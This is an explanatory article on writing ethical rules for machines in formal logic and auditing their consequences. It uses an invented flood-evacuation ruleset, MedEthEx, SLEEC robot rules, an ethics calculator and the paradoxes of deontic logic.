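# Writing ethical rules in formal logic, and what audits of them find

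## What a formal ethical ruleset is and what an audit does

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots behave in ethically acceptable ways. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*, and researchers held a first symposium on the subject in 2005. Some researchers write ethical rules as logical formulas, from which a program can derive what someone ought to do and show which rules led to that answer. A ruleset is a finite list of such rules, with their definitions and priorities. The formulas have exact consequences, including some that their writers never thought of. In an audit, people systematically compare what a ruleset implies with what its writers, or the people it affects, can accept.

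### Explicit rules and ethical advisers

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes by how ethics enters into them. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations only in its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a warning device in an aircraft alerts the pilots when they fly too near the ground, but neither contains any representation of honesty or safety. An explicit ethical agent contains general principles, applies them to particular situations, and can resolve conflicts between them. The other two classes are ethical impact agents, which merely have ethical consequences, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, as normal adult humans do. In an earlier version of the essay,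 *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the scheme's value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

A program that reasons from a ruleset is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first one, according to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Arkin's "ethical governor" was a software module for autonomous weapons. It intercepted each proposed use of lethal force, expressed the evidence about the situation in formal logic, and vetoed the action if it violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled.

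A ruleset can also be used for decision support instead of controlling a machine. The system recommends or ranks options, and a person decides. Moor counted such ethical advisers among his robots. One of his examples was the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina. He judged the human relief effort dangerously incompetent and thought a computer might one day decide more competently and fairly whom to help first. But he treated whether people should hand over a decision as a separate question from competence. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself. Dennis and Fisher point out that advisers also have more time to deliberate. A system advising a committee would have minutes, while a robot that must prevent an accident has fractions of a second.

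Supporters of explicit rules value them mainly because the person who decides needs some way to judge the advice. Dennis and Fisher observe that people put up with a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. If the rules are open to inspection, people can predict what the system will recommend and trace a recommendation that looks wrong to the rule or fact responsible. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, add that designers who write rules must settle on an ethical theory before they deploy the system, which leaves time to examine it. Systems that learn their behaviour from data are mostly black boxes. Moor also saw a benefit for ethics itself, since programming an abstract idea can do much to refine it.

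The same group of philosophers and engineers also describe the drawbacks of this approach. Designers have to code every piece of common sense explicitly. A general term such as "harm" can enter the program only in a reduced form, if at all, and with a single interpretation, although people interpret it differently in different contexts.

### The flood ruleset

An invented example shows how much can depend on one such term. A river is rising around a care home that has a west wing and an east wing. The emergency coordinator has time for one trip with one vehicle, which can hold the residents of one wing. An advisory program, called the adviser, evaluates three options: evacuate the west wing, evacuate the east wing, or stay. Either trip risks the vehicle. The adviser has four rules.

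- F1: Harming a person is forbidden.
- F2: Among the permitted options, recommend the one with the most total welfare.
- F3: Do not risk the vehicle unless keeping it safe would harm a person.
- F4: It is permissible to give up property to protect persons.

When two rules conflict, the earlier one takes priority. F2 never conflicts with the others, because it selects only from the options they allow.

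In symbols, F1 becomes:

∀a ∀x ((Person(x) ∧ Harms(a, x)) → FORB Do(a))

In words, for every option a and every x, if x is a person and a harms x, then doing a is forbidden. Person and Harms are predicates, symbols that are true or false of particular things. FORB is a deontic operator, a symbol for "it is forbidden that". Other deontic operators stand for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that", and these operators have their own logic. The domain is the set of things that "every" ranges over, here the residents, the staff, the vehicle and the three options. F1 does not protect a being outside the domain.

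The "unless" clause in F3 is a defeater, a clause that cancels what the rule requires when its condition holds. The order of the list sets the priorities. F1 also has lexical priority over F2, which means that no amount of welfare can outweigh a breach of F1. To apply F2, the adviser needs a welfare metric, a function that turns effects on beings into numbers or ranks it can compare. The four rules mention total welfare but do not define it.

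They do not define harm either, and philosophers have not settled on a definition. Most attempts involve causality, and according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), all of these have run into difficulties. The word has two natural readings here, and they lead the adviser to different results.

On the narrow reading, only acts count as harming. The water, not the coordinator, injures the residents, so Harms(stay, x) is false for every person x. Because staying keeps the vehicle safe and harms nobody, F3's defeater does not apply and F3 forbids both trips. Staying is the only option left, so F2 recommends it under any welfare metric, and nobody is evacuated.

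F3 overrides F4 because it comes earlier in the list, so F4 doesn't solve the problem, even though a trip would risk property to protect persons. An author could easily have chosen that order without much thought, because F3 already makes an exception for persons and F4 seems only to repeat it. If the author swaps the two rules, the trips become permissible on the narrow reading, and F2 can be used to choose between them.

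On the wide reading, failing to rescue a person also harms that person. Staying therefore harms the residents of both wings, so the defeater in F3 applies and F3 no longer blocks a trip. But a trip to either wing leaves the residents of the other in the water, which harms them. F1 so forbids all three options, and there are none left to select from under F2. Reordering F3 and F4 does not help, because F4 permits the loss of property but F1 still forbids the harm to the people left behind.

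| Option | Narrow reading: only acts harm | Wide reading: failing to rescue also harms |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the west wing | F3 forbids it | F1 forbids it (east wing left behind) |
| Evacuate the east wing | F3 forbids it | F1 forbids it (west wing left behind) |
| Stay | Permitted, so F2 recommends it | F1 forbids it (both wings left behind) |

In the second case, the coordinator might see an error, nothing, or a default recommendation, depending on how the programmer wrote the adviser. If the default is to stay, the outcome for the residents is the same as under the narrow reading, but for a different reason.

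Both readings have counterparts in the research literature. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles that programmers have tried to implement, notes that "do no harm" gives no clear guidance by itself where harm is inevitable, as it is for the adviser on the wide reading. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) finds an ambiguity close to the one in F1 in Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots may not "allow humanity to come to harm", which might refer to harm that an agent causes by inaction or to a failure to benefit. The paper proposes measuring harm against a default action. In the flood, someone would still have to choose the default, and if the default is staying, then staying cannot harm anyone.

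Most readers of F1 to F4 would probably expect the adviser to send the vehicle to one wing or the other. The rules yield that result if "harm" is narrow in F1 and wide in F3. F1 then forbids nothing, since no option involves a harmful act. The defeater in F3 applies, since staying would leave people to the flood, and F2 picks the trip with the most welfare. Human readers can switch between the two senses without noticing, but a single predicate Harms has the same meaning in every rule. The authors would have to write two predicates and decide which rule uses which.

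### Does the system follow its rules, and are they the right rules?

On the narrow reading, the adviser's recommendation to stay follows from the formulas, so a programmer would find no bug. Checking any such system therefore means asking both whether it follows its rules and whether the rules express what their authors meant. These questions correspond roughly to what software engineers call verification and validation. Charisi and colleagues put a step before both, specifying what the system should do in given circumstances. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher warned that the rules soon become complicated, so errors can enter either in coding them or in expressing them so that they reflect people's values. In one fairly simple case study with a care robot, the principle for choosing between actions divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical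 features.

Verification can be very thorough. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a robot that could step into the path of a person walking towards danger. They and their colleagues tested it with Asimov's three laws: a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second. They used a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a system, to check every way the laws could rank two or three candidate tasks, including ties. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the Third Law, every alternative violated the First or the Second.

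That result is a proof about the program. Dennis and Fisher say it did not establish whether the people concerned shared Asimov's preferences, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Moor pointed out that the inaction clause might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with their owners' plans, since most plans carry some risk. A robot that did so would pass the same kind of check. *Formal Raising* (2026) accurately describes the scope of such proofs when it credits earlier work with showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy".

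To check the policy itself, people need a standard from outside it. Usually they decide what the right course would be in a scenario, then see whether the rules lead to it. Dennis and Fisher did this for an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harm to people as the gravest violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft, and damage to property. The possible landing sites were a field with power lines overhead, a field with people in it, an empty public road, and an empty field. The model checker ran through every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. The tool was the same as in the robot study, but here the expected answers came from human judgement, so a failure would have counted against the rules.

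Such tests assume that someone knows the right answer. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an earlier proposal for an "ethical Turing test", which a program passes if a significant number of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. Moor was wary of comparing decisions this way because people often disagree about ethics, and he thought it more convincing to examine the justifications a machine gives. A ruleset is well suited to that. In the flood example, the justification for staying would cite F3 and the claim that staying harms nobody, so a coordinator would see at once which premise to dispute.

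Another response to moral disagreement is to ask the people concerned. Designers elicit these people's values, write them as explicit rules, and ask the same people to approve the rules. One might argue that a program that follows the approved rules is correct by construction and needs no further check. A care robot project relied partly on this kind of review. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports interviews in which academic experts went through the robot's social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules one by one and considered whether any were missing. The experts generally found the rules correct and effective and suggested minor wording changes. One proposed refining the first rule to give the user more autonomy.

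Reading the rules is worthwhile, but it can miss their consequences. Dennis and Fisher argue this from a failure in their own work. They had modelled a smart home that controlled the lights and could start an evacuation, and they gave it the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine requires that the good outweigh the bad and that nothing bad serve as the means to the good. In the model, people's safety had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because it consumes resources.

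Then a fire broke out at night. Turning on the lights and calling an evacuation had a positive balance of 10 − 1 = 9. But people could not find their way out in the dark, so the lights were a means to their safety. Because the lights had a negative value, the doctrine prohibited the plan. An evacuation in the dark would have been useless, so the house did not call one.

Each piece of the model looks harmless. Electricity costs money, people need light to leave a building, and the doctrine has a long history. Dennis and Fisher had missed the consequence themselves, and they think many people would have, especially those without training in following a reasoning system through to its conclusions. This is strong evidence against relying on sign-off alone, although it is a single case from a simplified model. It also supports the claim that errors in explicit rules are traceable, since they could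 trace the failure to one condition of the doctrine and one number.

Even after the error was traced, the researchers who built the system could not agree on a satisfactory way to correct it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the consumption of resources, as a further effect of the lights being on. Consuming resources does not help anyone to see, so the harm is no longer a means to the escape, and the doctrine no longer blocks the plan. This works here, but it changes the description of the situation, not the rule. If modellers may always separate the bad part of a means from the part that achieves the goal, they could get almost any harmful means past the doctrine.

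## How a moral principle becomes a formula

The smart home did not order an evacuation because its modellers had given lit lamps a value of −1. Anyone who turns a moral principle into formulas makes many such decisions before a program derives anything. They decide which people, things and options exist in the model, which facts the system can observe, which features of an option matter, how finely to grade those features, and what the program should assume when it has no information.

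*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys programs based on Kant's categorical imperative, the doctrine of double effect, several kinds of utilitarianism, the laws of war and the UK's Highway Code. In areas with less established guidelines, such as aviation and driving, researchers sometimes design their own rules. Programs that judge options by their consequences are popular, perhaps the most popular kind, because they are easy to modify. Some maximise utility without specifying what it consists of.

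It can be hard to tell which ethical theory a program contains. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues classified 48 ethical machines from 49 papers. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged the ethical theory behind each machine, and after several rounds they could not agree on four of the papers. When the team sent its classifications to the machines' developers, 18 replied, and 12 of those proposed changes, mostly minor.

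### Duty profiles: MedEthEx

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) want to make ethics computable, partly to avert harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines. Their program, MedEthEx, advises health-care workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment the worker recommended, and the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

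The team took its duties from three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming the patient, and to promote the patient's welfare. It left out the fourth, justice. The duties are prima facie, meaning each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

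Suppose a patient refuses a drug out of an irrational fear and would come to some harm without it. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Do no harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Promote welfare | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The duties conflict, so the program needs a principle for weighing them. The team derived one from examples rather than writing it themselves. They used inductive logic programming, a learning method that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The positive examples were four cases with the right answer attached, and the negative examples were the same four cases with the options reversed. The program produced this principle: challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any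 violation of the duty not to harm or a severe violation of the duty to promote welfare.

On the invented scale, trying again is preferable if either of these lines holds:

- Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δno-harm ≥ 1
- Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δwelfare ≥ 3

Δ stands for the difference in the last column of the table. The fearful patient's case satisfies the first line, so MedEthEx would advise the worker to try again. If the refusal were fully autonomous, accepting it would score +2 on autonomy and Δ would be −3. Neither line would then be satisfied, so MedEthEx would advise the worker to accept the refusal.

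*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx differently, saying that it multiplies each duty by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the greatest sum. The developers themselves describe thresholds and no sum. The difference matters to an auditor because in a weighted sum enough harm would eventually outweigh even a fully autonomous refusal, while under the learned principle no amount of harm does.

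The evidence for the principle is narrow. The dilemma allows only 18 cases on the team's scale, and the principle gave the expected answer in the 14 that the team had not used for training. But the expected answers came from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Buchanan and Brock, and the team assumed that other bioethicists agreed. The result shows that a short rule can reproduce one consistent set of judgements, though it is little evidence that those judgements are right.

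*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) extends the method to other fields. In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. Each option is scored on preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to persons. Anderson and Anderson's program, GenEth, derived a principle with five alternative conditions from six judged cases. For example, an option is preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher than another on staying in lane or on preventing imminent harm to persons.

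The two conditions can conflict, as when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control to hold the lane does better on staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone does better on preventing harm, so the principle ranks each option above the other. The principle fits all six training cases because none of them set lane-keeping against a person's safety. Anderson and Anderson present it as provisional and expect more cases to refine it.

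GenEth can expose a missing feature. If ethicists enter two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and they must either withdraw a verdict or find a difference between the cases. They then add that difference as a new feature or grade an existing feature more finely. This works only if someone thinks of both cases.

### Logic programs with exceptions

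Ethicists commonly say that moral rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions. In *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, Ganascia takes this as given and sets out to compute what different ethical theories imply. In answer set programming, an author writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that the whole program supports. A program can have one answer set, several or none.

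Rule F3 of the flood ruleset, which protects the vehicle unless keeping it safe would harm a person, takes two lines and a few facts:

```
forbidden(A) ← risks(A, vehicle), not harm_if_safe.
harm_if_safe ← person(X), harms(stay, X).

risks(west, vehicle).
risks(east, vehicle).
person(resident).
```

The conclusion is to the left of the arrow and its conditions are to the right. Given these facts, the solver returns forbidden(west) and forbidden(east). If the coordinator adds the fact harms(stay, resident), the solver derives harm_if_safe and no longer returns either prohibition. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the rule's author would have to list every exception in advance.

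The word "not" here means that the program contains nothing to support the statement. A coordinator who has not yet entered any harm therefore gets the same advice as one who has established that there is none. In an emergency, it is common for harms not to have been entered yet and rare for a coordinator to have ruled them out.

An author can also choose the opposite default. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, gave a customer-service chatbot this starting rule:

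```
unethical(V) ← not_correct(V), answer(V).
```

With the underscore, not_correct is an ordinary predicate that somebody has to enter as a fact before the rule applies, so an unchecked answer passes. A reader could easily miss the underscore, but without it, "not correct(V)" would make the rule reject every answer that nobody had shown to be correct.

The chatbot was meant to learn further rules from labelled conversations, as MedEthEx did from judged cases. The first example was an unsupported claim that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, and the resulting rule classed every answer as unethical. A second example, an acceptable answer backed by evidence, narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. The trainer then gave the program two answers that exploited emotions, labelling one unethical, which also spread a false belief, and the other acceptable, which did not.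 The program learned a rule against spreading false beliefs that did not mention exploiting emotions, although Dyoub and colleagues had said that frightening or saddening customers to manipulate them was unethical. An auditor who read the labels could find the cause, which is that "exploits emotions" covers both manipulation and ordinary advertising.

Ganascia's programs apply the method to whole moral theories, with lying as the test case. In an Aristotelian version, the author supplies a comparison such as worse(murder, lie), and the program can then recommend a lie that prevents a murder. The Kantian version contains these two lines:

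```
possible_society ← trust(P).
← not possible_society.
```

A rule with nothing to the left of the arrow is a constraint. It discards every answer set in which its conditions hold, which here means every answer set without possible_society. If other rules extend the agent's maxim to everyone and allow nobody to trust a liar, no rule can derive possible_society from a maxim of lying. The solver finds no answer set, so the maxim fails Kant's test.

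As written, the first line needs only a single P, so one trustworthy person is enough to make a society possible. Kant set no such threshold. This threshold makes no difference while everyone follows the same maxim, but it would if the author added exceptions for some people.

Ganascia also encoded the theory of Benjamin Constant, who objected to Kant that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) applies a similar idea to Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo, lies to his captors about where a comrade is hiding, and the comrade turns out to be in the place he named. One version of the theory permits a lie when the hearer does not deserve the truth. A stricter version adds that the lie must not lead to anything worse than the truth would have. The program permitted both lies in the scenario under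 either version.

The program also has two consequentialist theories. One uses the utility Pablo can expect at the time, and the other uses the total utility that actually results, so the twist in the story can lead them to different verdicts. The rules stay the same from story to story, and only the facts and utilities change. The consequentialist verdicts became more refined when the program compared complete decisions, including silence and evasion, instead of judging each utterance by itself.

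An author can handle exceptions by ranking properties instead of writing "unless" clauses. *Formal Raising* presents a program with a table of independent properties, including protection of life at priority 100, avoidance of serious harm at 90, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. To compare two options, the program goes down the priorities until it reaches one where they violate different numbers of properties, then chooses the option with fewer violations there. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth violates protection of life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie. Its explanation can still list the lie as a violation, whereas an "unless" clause would hide it.

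The program counts violated properties, not the people affected, so leaving three residents in the flood would count the same as leaving thirty. If abandoning people to the flood both endangers life and causes serious harm, all three options tie, including staying. The program reports a tie as undecided instead of picking an option arbitrarily.

### "When, then, unless" rules

Lawyers and care workers rarely read logic programs. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a way to write rules with ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users. These are called SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five kinds of norm in the title. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. They chose the robot's tasks with potential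 users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

The team first lists what the robot can perceive and do. Events happen at a moment and have names with a capital letter, such as HumanOnFloor and CallEmergencySupport. Measures are values the robot can read when it needs them, such as userOccupied. Next, the participants choose principles and find a proxy for each, something concrete that can stand in for it. In this project a person's assent stands in for autonomy, and the robot's voice recognition supplies the measure humanAssents. Only then do they write rules, which have this form:

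```
when event and condition then response within time
unless condition then other response
```

The first condition, the time limit and the "unless" line are optional. If an "unless" condition holds, its response replaces the original one, or the rule does not apply if no response is given. If several "unless" conditions hold, the outermost one takes precedence.

The robot's rule about falls begins with a duty of care:

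```
when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

This ignores what the person wants. Somebody who has slipped and is getting up may not want an ambulance, so the participants added a defeater:

```
unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

But an unconscious person cannot assent either. The rule now stopped the robot from calling for help in the case where help was most urgent. An automatic check exposed this, and another found that the ban could block a call about a fire (in discussing that conflict, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes, not four). They narrowed the defeater and shortened the ban:

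```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot had no way to measure userResponsive, so the correction also required a new capability. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to look for a response. Calinescu and colleagues expect teams to go back and forth like this between rules and capabilities. They recommend that a team abandon the project if it cannot find a stable combination of the two.

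An auditor could still question decisions in the revised rule. The measure humanAssents is false when the user refuses, but also when the user misunderstands the question or the software mishears the answer. The new condition distinguishes refusal from silence but not from confusion, although the robot is meant for people with cognitive impairments. Once the minute has passed, the rule neither forbids nor requires a call.

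Errors can also return when a rule is implemented in a robot. Calinescu and colleagues write that a runtime safeguard enforcing the revised rule would block a call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This summary omits the userResponsive condition, so a programmer who worked from it could bring back the failure that the condition was meant to remove.

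### A calculator with weights set by feel

All the rules so far leave some choices unranked. A calculator ranks every choice by converting it into numbers. One example is the "ethics calculator" presented on the online forum LessWrong and revised in January 2024. Its author hoped it would help a future general AI system choose whatever maximises expected long-term value. In this calculator, something has value to the extent that it supports life and experiences that are positive on balance. The author calls the approach basically utilitarian, but it also gives value to upholding rights.

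The method begins with two short lists, one of ways to build value and one of ways to destroy it. Other acts are described by combining entries. Burning down someone's property, for example, violates property rights and destroys property, and may also involve pain, lasting illness or death. Each entry has a weight, which the calculator uses to add up the value each option is expected to build and destroy.

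In an invented example, a rescuer could break into a locked pharmacy for a drug that has a 10% chance of saving a life. A saved life counts for 1,000, the violation of property rights for 60 and the broken door for 5. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the harms total 65, so breaking in has a net value of 35. If the rights violation counts for 120 instead, the net value falls to −25.

The author set the weights by "feel" to match personal ethical intuitions, and says they are open to debate. The author also suggests that the weights could vary only within limited ranges before the results became obviously counterintuitive. That is plausible for extreme cases, since a calculator that let a person die to save a door would seem clearly wrong. But in the pharmacy case, neither 60 nor 120 gives an absurd answer, so intuitions about clear cases do not determine the weight. The author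 wanted rights to count strongly so that a powerful system could not violate them on a massive scale for the greater good.

The lists depend on moral views as much as the weights do. The author classed masochistic and sadistic pleasures as destructions of value, arguing that they involve not taking responsibility for one's emotions and so lower self-esteem. A reader objected that many sane and intelligent people enjoy consensual versions. The author agreed that the terms needed clarifying and said they covered only pleasure that comes with self-loathing. Changing a weight would not have answered the objection, which was about what belonged in the category.

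The author acknowledges other limits. The post reports no wildly counterintuitive results, but only an "admittedly very limited number" of scenarios had been tried. Some of the weight equations, including the one for a death, are rough first approximations. The calculations do not yet handle uncertain inputs, and the public code is a demonstration with fewer entries than the full lists. The same reader suggested comparing the results with the damages civil courts award for different harms. The author had looked only at criminal sentences and did not expect the first version to agree with the courts. The comparison would still be useful because it would test the weights against judgements other than the author's own.

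The author also considered using the calculator for decision support. It could refuse to help with any option that did not involve the fewest rights violations, or refuse only above a threshold of damage. The threshold would leave people room to make mistakes and learn from them, but it would be another number that someone had to choose.

### What an auditor can see

The same five decisions turn up in different places in the four methods:

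| Decision | MedEthEx | Answer set version of F3 | SLEEC rule on falls | Ethics calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | One patient and two options | Whatever the facts name | One user, with named events and measures | The options and effects someone enters |
| What the system can observe | The worker's answers to its questions | The facts the coordinator enters | What the robot's sensors and software detect | Estimates that someone supplies |
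| Which features matter | Three duties | Risk to the vehicle, harm to a person | A fall, assent, responsiveness | Two lists of effects on value |
| How to grade them | −2 to +2 | True or false | True or false, with time limits | Weights set by feel |
| What happens by default | Accept the refusal | Treat unsupported statements as false | Call for help | Score doing nothing by its own builds and destructions of value |

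An auditor who doubts a weight in the calculator can change it and see at once which recommendations change. But the auditor cannot tell from the number why a right counts for 60 and not 120. Anderson and Anderson point out that when a principle is learned from cases, people can trace each clause back to the judgements that produced it. A critic can then dispute a particular judgement. The thresholds in such a principle are harder to adjust by hand, since a change that fixes one case may stop the principle from fitting others.

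An answer set program states its exceptions explicitly, and an auditor can add or remove a fact to see whether a conclusion still follows. Missing facts are harder to notice because the solver treats them the same as facts known to be false. SLEEC rules are the easiest for outsiders to read. They reduce a principle such as autonomy to something a microphone can detect, in this case humanAssents. Only that term appears in the rules, so a reader can trace it back to autonomy only if the team has recorded which proxy stands for which principle.

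None of these formulas determines whether a real event fits its predicates. A health-care worker has to judge whether fear makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, and a coordinator has to decide whether staying harms the residents. *Formal Raising* acknowledges the same limit, using the example of an assistant that puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. If the input labels that pressure non-manipulative, the program can reason correctly and still approve it. An auditor therefore needs both the rules and a sample of real situations, with the inputs that people or sensors produced for them.

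## Obligation, exceptions and priorities

The flood rules contain the words "forbidden", "permissible" and "unless". Each logic has its own principles for these words, so two programs with the same rules and facts can derive different duties if they use different logics.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and related ideas. Georg Henrik von Wright made it a field of study in 1951, modelling it on the logic of necessity and possibility. The most cited system, standard deontic logic, adds a single operator, OB, to ordinary propositional logic, where OB p means "it is obligatory that p". It defines the other notions in terms of OB, so p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (OB ¬p) and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬OB ¬p).

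The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives three principles about obligation:

- K: OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q). If an implication is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- D: OB p → ¬OB ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then OB p is a theorem too.

The system also includes every tautology and modus ponens, the step from p and p → q to q.

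Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is ideal if everyone in it fulfils every obligation that holds in the actual world. OB p is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. Principle D is equivalent to assuming that there is always at least one ideal world.

The flood rules can break that assumption. On the wide reading of harm, F1 forbids all three options, so in an ideal world the coordinator takes none of them. But the coordinator has to take one. If the authors enter that as a fixed truth, no world is ideal and the ruleset contradicts D. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Removing D does not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that a single dilemma would still make everything both obligatory and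 forbidden. The adviser would then list irrelevant acts, such as repainting the vehicle, among the coordinator's duties.

In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call the "standard" in "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, since specialists no longer treat the system as the standard. It is still the usual benchmark, and its paradoxes show which principles cause problems.

### Posting letters and gentle murder

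Two of the paradoxes depend on RM, a rule that follows from K and Necessitation: if p → q is a theorem, so is OB p → OB q. Under this plausible-sounding rule, anyone who must do something must also do whatever that logically entails.

Alf Ross published his paradox in 1941. Let p stand for posting a letter and b for burning it.

1. OB p (the letter ought to be posted)
2. p → (p ∨ b) (a tautology)
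3. OB p → OB(p ∨ b) (from 2, by RM)
4. OB(p ∨ b) (from 1 and 3)

Someone who burns the letter fulfils the obligation in line 4. One can reply that this person still breaks the duty in line 1. This reply works if a program checks every obligation, but a program that scored options by the number of duties they fulfil would give the burner some credit.

Permissions cause a related problem. A host who says "you may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" normally means that the guest may choose either, but in standard deontic logic neither separate permission follows. If an author adds a principle to make both follow, the program can go from "p is permitted" to "p or q is permitted" and then to "q is permitted", whatever q is, so a single permission makes everything permissible. It is safer to write two separate permissions.

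James Forrester's paradox (1984) concerns a man who is going to kill his mother. Let k stand for killing her and g for killing her gently.

1. OB ¬k (he ought not to kill her)
2. k → OB g (if he kills her, he ought to do it gently)
3. k (he kills her)
4. OB g (from 2 and 3)
5. g → k (killing gently is killing)
6. OB g → OB k (from 5, by RM)
7. OB k (from 4 and 6)

So he ought to kill her, which also contradicts line 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one must either give up RM or read line 2 in a way that does not support modus ponens. Rules that limit damage often have the same form as line 2. An author might forbid a care robot to restrain patients and add that if it does restrain one, it must do so gently. As soon as the robot restrained a patient, the program would derive a duty to restrain that patient.

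### When a duty is already broken

Roderick Chisholm's paradox (1963) arises without RM. It has four premises: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming; and he does not go. Let g stand for going and t for telling.

1. OB g
2. OB(g → t)
3. ¬g → OB ¬t
4. ¬g
5. OB t (from 1 and 2, by K)
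6. OB ¬t (from 3 and 4)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict D, although the story is consistent. Rewriting line 3 as OB(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but that formula already follows from line 1, and so does OB(¬g → t). Jones always goes in the ideal worlds, so any statement about what he does if he stays at home is vacuously true there. Rewriting line 2 as g → OB t makes it follow vacuously from line 4. Almost all deontic logicians agree that no combination of OB and ordinary implication captures Chisholm's third sentence.

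An emergency adviser often faces this problem. Suppose the staff of a care home ought to evacuate the west wing by six o'clock. If they do, they ought to cut the wing's power, but if they don't, they ought to leave it on because the residents upstairs need the lifts. Six o'clock passes and nobody has left. In all the ideal worlds, the wing is empty and the power is off. An adviser that based its advice on those worlds would recommend cutting the power while residents were in the lifts.

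The most popular repair is a conditional operator, O(q/p), which means "q is obligatory, given p". It relies on a ranking of all worlds, rather than a division into ideal ones and the rest. O(q/p) is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. In the example, the best worlds are those where the wing is empty and the power is off, followed by those where the residents are still inside and the power is on. The worst are those where the residents are inside without power. "Cut the power, given that they have left" and "leave it on, given that they have not" are then both true and do not conflict. The same method handles Forrester's case. Given that the man kills, the gentle way is best, but it does not follow that he ought to kill.

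With this repair, the people writing the rules have to rank bad situations as well as describe good ones. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, shows that standard deontic logic results if the ranking is reflexive, transitive and connected (any two worlds can be compared). Without those conditions, duties can conflict. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* also recommends starting from preferences, but leaves open which type of preference relation is best.

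A more practical problem is that the adviser needs a rule for when to act on a conditional duty. "Leave the power on, given that they are still inside" and the fact that they are still inside do not together imply that the staff ought, without qualification, to leave the power on, because the unconditional duties still describe the best worlds overall. Loewer and Belzer found in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that logicians had proposed two quite different conditional operators, each capturing only part of how "ought" works.

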